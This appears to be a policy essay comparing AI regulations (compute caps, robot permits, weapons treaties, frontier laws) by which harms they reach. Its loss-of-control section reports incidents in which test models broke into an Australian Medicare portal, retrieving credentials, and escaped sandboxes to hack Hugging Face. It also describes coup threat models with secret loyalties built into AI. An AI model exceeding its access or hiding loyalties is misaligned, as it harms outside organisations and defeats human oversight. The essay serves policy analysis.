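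Chips might eventually be built to enforce a limit. Sastry and colleagues suggested a built-in cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to, a way to disable chips remotely, and a "start switch" that several parties would have to operate together to begin a risky training run, similar to the controls on some nuclear weapons. All three are still being researched. A remote off switch would tempt hackers, since anyone who took control of it could shut down the services that depend on the chips.

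### Robots and drones

Inspectors could probably find a large robot industry, because its huge factories would be easy to see by satellite. But once the robots leave the factory, they look much the same whether or not their owner has a permit. Plan A's special economic zones would help inspectors tell the difference.

Small drones are much harder to count, because workshops can assemble them from ordinary parts. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the 16 million drones made in 2025, they would still miss 160,000, which could all fit in one large warehouse and would use no power and send no signals while stored there.

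The ICRC's proposals would restrict how a weapon selects its targets, so counting drones wouldn't enforce them. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot and install different software after they leave. A strike may look the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

Russell's suggestion to separate a drone's computer from its firing circuit is more promising, because an inspector can examine wiring. But it wouldn't work for drones that explode when they hit something. The software that steers such a drone also determines what it blows up, so it needs no separate firing command.

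The remaining option is to investigate after an attack. A treaty could require armies to record who launched each weapon, what kinds of target it could attack, and how long it stayed active. Investigators could then compare these records with the wreckage and witness accounts. But the army would hold the records, and a government that had broken the treaty would have strong reason to destroy or hide them.

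### Nuclear, chemical and landmine agreements

Supporters of limits on compute often cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures the uranium and plutonium at declared sites, seals containers and installs cameras. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. That amount depends on physics and hardly changes, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model. Bomb-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, but the chips that could train a dangerous model are mostly used for ordinary work.

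The nuclear example suggests that rivals can develop inspection methods before they trust each other. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that this Joint Verification Experiment helped later arms-control agreements. The United States and China could test inspection methods at a single data centre without first agreeing to any limit.

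The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to limits on chips because many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary industrial uses. Companies declare production above set quantities, and inspectors visit. Chips are harder to check because they keep no trace of past computations, whereas inspectors can find traces of nerve agent in a sample. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. MIRI's draft also relies partly on challenge inspections, and governments may be just as reluctant to demand them.

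The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectors. Members report their own stockpiles and destroy them, and campaigners publicise violations. This has worked fairly well because mines are easy to identify and the treaty bans every anti-personnel type. Violations involving drones would be harder to identify, since many drones would be legal in one mode and illegal in another. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still do some good without inspections because a few hidden weapons wouldn't defeat its purpose, whereas even one hidden system could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

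### If a deal breaks down

MIRI's proposed coalition would respond to cheating with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if these failed. Plan A prepares for such disruption in advance. It calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, which Forethought's Tom Davidson describes in detail.

Under one proposal, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, but would lose its own in return. Each country's chip factories and robots would also have to stay where the other could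 attack them, so that a country that cheated couldn't rebuild.

If this threat fails, the chips added under the deal become what Davidson calls "dry tinder" for a faster intelligence explosion. Plan A's authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so:

speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)

The hundredfold growth by 2033 gives a 25-fold speed-up, and another hundredfold by 2040 makes it 625-fold. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040. The cheat could also use powerful algorithms that companies had published but the deal had banned. More companies and countries would have enough chips by then, so each would have more rivals to fear and a stronger reason to cheat first.

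Davidson raised the problem when he commented on a draft, and he says the authors are aware of it. Their answer is to destroy compute. Davidson accepts that there is also a safety reason for adding chips. With plenty of compute, companies can run very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can follow, but with less they would have to rely on smaller, more efficient models that may reason in a form nobody can read.

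Davidson doubts that destroying compute would work in time. If it took days to detect cheating, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied the model somewhere safe. The cheater could also have disabled the off switches and sent troops to defend the data centres.

He is most concerned that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from attacking American data centres, since it would lose its own, along with the factories and robots that by then do most of its economy's physical work. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. Some chips stay in storage where they could not be destroyed, and the United States holds 80% of these to China's 8%, so China would go from having over half as much compute as the United States to having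 a tenth.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could stop it. It would also let machines make the kind of decision that campaigners against autonomous weapons want left to people.

How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a new danger.

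Davidson leans towards instead starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. One risk is that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and he isn't sure which approach is safer. His best argument for the ban is that governments could easily allow more chips later if inspections and compute destruction proved reliable. If they allowed more chips first and then found that neither worked, they would have to persuade companies to scrap data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars.

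## Which harms each rule reaches

A rule can only prevent the harms it applies to, however well inspectors enforce it. The table is based on everyone obeying each rule, so it shows the most each rule could achieve. "Reveals" means a government would learn of the danger but would need some other power to stop it.

| Rule | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse | War and automated killing | Concentration of power | Mass unemployment |
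|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a compute threshold | Reveals some cases | Reveals, for large models | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Licence to release a model | Prevents some cases, after release only | Prevents, for new large models | No effect | May worsen | No effect |
| MIRI's ceiling and research ban | Prevents | Prevents new dangers, not existing ones | Little effect | Prevents rule by superintelligence | Limits |
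| Cap on research compute | Delays | Delays | Little effect | Delays | May speed up |
| Robot permits | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Pay for a dividend |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Little effect | Makes some weapons harder to buy | Prevents some cases | Prevents some cases | No effect |
| Product and use rules | Little effect | Prevent some hijacking | No effect | Little effect | No effect |

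### Loss of control

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release, without all the safeguards of its public products. For one task, the model was supposed to use published statistics to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

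It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It then ran commands, read internal files and wrote some files of its own, according to the company's statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

The model was still looking for its statistic, not trying to seize power, but it had broken into a government computer. OpenAI didn't record the breach until about 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It took another 29 days to email the Australian agency, at an inbox kept for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote in that email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but in its statement of 28 September it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other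 things. A government that relies on a company's first report may therefore get an incomplete account.

Laws that take effect when a company releases a model are little use here, because OpenAI never planned to release this one. California's SB 53 has a reporting duty that doesn't depend on release, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state decided that even the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the company, fell below the law's reporting threshold. The Medicare breach would presumably have fallen below it too.

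OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to extend it to models in training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits this description well. The duty to monitor would help more than a reporting deadline, because a deadline that starts when the company discovers a breach would have changed nothing in the first 54 days.

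Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research and development before release as exempt. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains that the duties to test a model and report incidents apply only once the provider has put it on the European market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that later ones may not be. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

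The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews, cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Formal cases could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. These cases may settle whether the research exemption still applies once a model has left the laboratory by itself.

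The bills before Congress differ more in how far they would have covered this breach. The MONITOR Act's release licence would not have applied. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government staff test models before companies use them internally, but this model broke into the portal while it was still in training and testing. The staff might have noticed the breach sooner than OpenAI did, though they would have had to search the same billions of runs.

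MIRI's ceiling would almost certainly have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could not have trained a new frontier model with 10^24 FLOP. A cap on research compute would have meant fewer experiments but might still have allowed this one. OpenAI could have prevented the breach with less disruption than either limit would cause by keeping the model off the live internet, as it now does during training.

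Isolation works less well against more capable models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped test environments designed to keep them off the internet by exploiting flaws in the software. A law that requires isolation would probably prevent breaches like June's and some like July's. Someone who expects models to get much better at escaping has good reason to want a ceiling as well.

Australia plans to regulate AI development directly. In November, its government announced a regulator that would enforce security controls at every stage of development and require companies to report "misaligned behavior" quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of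 Australian healthcare system* (2026). Asked whether one of its models could breach water or gas facilities, he said the company didn't know because that would depend on the facility's own security. The Australian legislation, due in 2027, will apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so a foreign laboratory with no business there could ignore it.

### Mass-casualty misuse

All the American frontier bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only for large models or large developers. They therefore offer less protection if smaller models already give dangerous help.

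Some models that don't appear to exceed 10^26 FLOP can answer difficult questions about virology. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. CSIS, using Epoch AI's public estimates, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, and o3 wasn't among them. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

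Laboratory work takes more than correct answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't enable novices to do a virologist's work, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

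Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as someone who downloaded the model might. The copy still did worse than o3 in biology and stayed below OpenAI's "high risk" level. MIRI estimates that training the original took about half the compute of the EU threshold. A model that no compute threshold covered was therefore fairly close to the leading models, but those were not yet known to be dangerous enough for this to matter. Once a larger model reaches the high-risk level, the trend towards more efficient training will give models below the thresholds the same ability within a few years.

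Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Multiplying these two numbers by six, the usual estimate of training compute, gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. In 2025 biologists used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. As a precaution, the developers had excluded viruses that infect people from the training data, but no frontier law required this. President Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, which Evo 2 would have exceeded, but the newer American laws left that threshold out.

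A release licence is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. A compute ceiling would stop new models of this kind but leave existing ones in circulation. For biological weapons, governments could also regulate the materials. If companies that make DNA to order had to screen every request, the screening would apply whichever model had helped the buyer and however much compute had gone into it.

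### War and automated killing

A compute threshold has no practical effect on the software in an armed drone. Suppose a small model needs 10 billion operations to look for people in one picture. Training takes about three times as much per picture. If the developer runs through 100,000 pictures 500 times, the total is:

3 × 10^10 × 10^5 × 500 = 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do this in about an hour. The computation required is less than a six-thousandth of the amount at which MIRI would begin monitoring, and 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train more than 60 million such models. Any threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover students' homework.

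Civilian rules often do not cover armed forces. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act guide* notes that the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's Machinery Regulation has a similar exemption.

A treaty on autonomous weapons has the opposite gap. It would apply to machines that select and attack targets, which a superintelligence in training does not do. A country could comply fully with the ICRC's proposal and still train a system that might end up controlling its army. The treaty would help a little if it reduced the number of weapons that software alone can fire. Russell's proposal to keep a weapon's computer separate from its firing circuit would help more, because a rogue AI with no reason to obey a treaty still couldn't fire a weapon it has no connection to.

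Neither kind of rule deals with AI that advises commanders. If two governments act within minutes on a system's warning of an attack, a false alarm could start a war even though people made every decision. MIRI's ceiling would limit new large models for this purpose, but armies could keep using old ones. A better remedy, which none of the main proposals includes, would be an agreement on how long leaders must wait before acting on such a warning, particularly where nuclear weapons are involved.

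### Concentration of power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its models. Those models might then pass the loyalty on to other models they help create, including those that armies use. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons and attack computer systems.

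The number of robots matters much less here than who commands them. The United States has roughly 2 million active soldiers and police officers. Under Plan A's cap, it could have 80 million robots in 2032, so someone who controlled one in forty would command about as many robots as the country has soldiers and police. A cap low enough to prevent that would also rule out most of the worthwhile civilian uses of robots.

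Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and the systems to refuse illegal orders. They recommend audits for secret loyalties by people who know how to look for them, which a licensing office could in principle require. But CSIS found that the American state bills address weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks with little human control, and loss of control. A model that helps overthrow a government on its owner's instructions fits none of these categories very well.

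Licences could add to the danger, because the officials who decide which models the public may use would have access to the ones they withhold. In June 2026 the White House briefly decided who could use Anthropic's Mythos. A licensing law would need to limit what the government may do with models it has refused to license, but the 2026 bills focus on what companies may do.

Rules almost everywhere fail to guard against a coup because they exempt governments. The Massachusetts bill on armed robots has exemptions much like the European ones, and a president can have the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons rewritten. Some exemption is reasonable, because an army can't defend a country under the rules for warehouse robots. But a general exemption removes the rules for the people best placed to carry out a coup and doesn't replace those rules with others.

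A weapons treaty is the main exception, since its purpose is to bind governments. If it banned the development of autonomous weapons that target people, a ruler who wanted such weapons would have to break it openly or build them in secret. A protocol under the CCW might be weaker. The convention covers wars between countries and, since a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but it expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed drones to put down protests could argue that the protocol didn't apply. Campaigners worried about dictatorship should therefore prefer a ban on possession, like the one in the landmine treaty, to a rule about conduct in war.

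MIRI's ceiling would prevent anyone from using a superintelligence to rule, because nobody would have one, but it would not restrict a force of simpler robots.

### Mass unemployment

Plan A does not claim that its robot cap would save many jobs, and the cap is too high to do so. A robot that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If robots could do every job, 80 million of them could do the work of 336 million people, about twice the number employed in the United States today.

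The price of a permit wouldn't protect workers either. If a $30,000 robot with a $200,000 permit works continuously for five years, it costs $5.25 an hour before power and repairs, a wage few people could live on.

A cap designed to protect jobs would have to be far lower than Plan A's, which would allow some 60 million new robots in 2032. People work for about 40 years, so roughly one worker in forty retires each year, or 4 million of 160 million American workers. If robots took only the jobs those people left, nobody would have to be dismissed, though young people would have fewer jobs open to them. About 950,000 new robots a year would be enough to fill those 4 million jobs.

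A quota on robots would also not protect people who lose office jobs to software. Limits on research compute could even hurt them at first. In Dean and Larsen's example, these limits would give a company's customers 2.7 times as much computing power as before. A hospital would benefit from the extra computing power, but it could also use it to automate the work of its billing clerks.

Taxes and benefits fit this harm better. Governments can introduce them when people begin to lose work and increase them if they prove too small, but they can't wait and adjust in this way with an engineered pandemic. Taxes can also raise money earlier than permits. A permit has value only while the cap holds production down, and Plan A's cap may not do that until after 2032. Until then, permits would cost almost nothing and fund no dividend, even as robots replaced people. A tax on each robot, or on the profits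 of the companies that own them, would raise money from the first robot.

The best argument for a quota is that it would slow job losses for a few years. A retraining programme can cope with 4 million people a year more easily than with 40 million, and a government that waits to see how many jobs disappear may be too late to set one up. This argument applies even if the government relies mainly on taxes afterwards.

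Taxes have two weaknesses that quotas don't solve either. First, a country can only tax companies and machines within its reach, so an American dividend would do nothing for a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American model. Second, people who live on a dividend depend on whoever pays it. Without jobs they can't strike, so they can only protect themselves by voting, which works only while elections still decide who governs. Unemployment could therefore lead to a permanent loss of political power. The remedy, as with coups, is to limit who can command the machines.

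### Gaps and overlaps in current law

No law in force caps a country's total number of chips or robots to prevent any of these harms. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs to machines, though in most American states it runs out after 26 weeks. A government that wants to use AI against its own citizens still has to get round constitutions and courts, but the new AI laws add almost no further obstacle. The frontier laws also largely exclude small specialised models, regardless of what those models can do.

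Large commercial models, by contrast, fall under several laws. The EU, California and Illinois regulate their most serious risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. A robot sold in Europe still comes under both machinery law and cybersecurity law, although the EU removed one overlap in July 2026.

The laws overlap but set different reporting deadlines. If a released model caused a serious cyberattack that met every law's definition, its developer would generally have 15 days to report it to California and, from January, 72 hours to report it to New York. The EU's code of practice would give it five days, according to CSIS. But when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into the Medicare portal, no law clearly required the company to tell anyone. ABC News reported in November that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.
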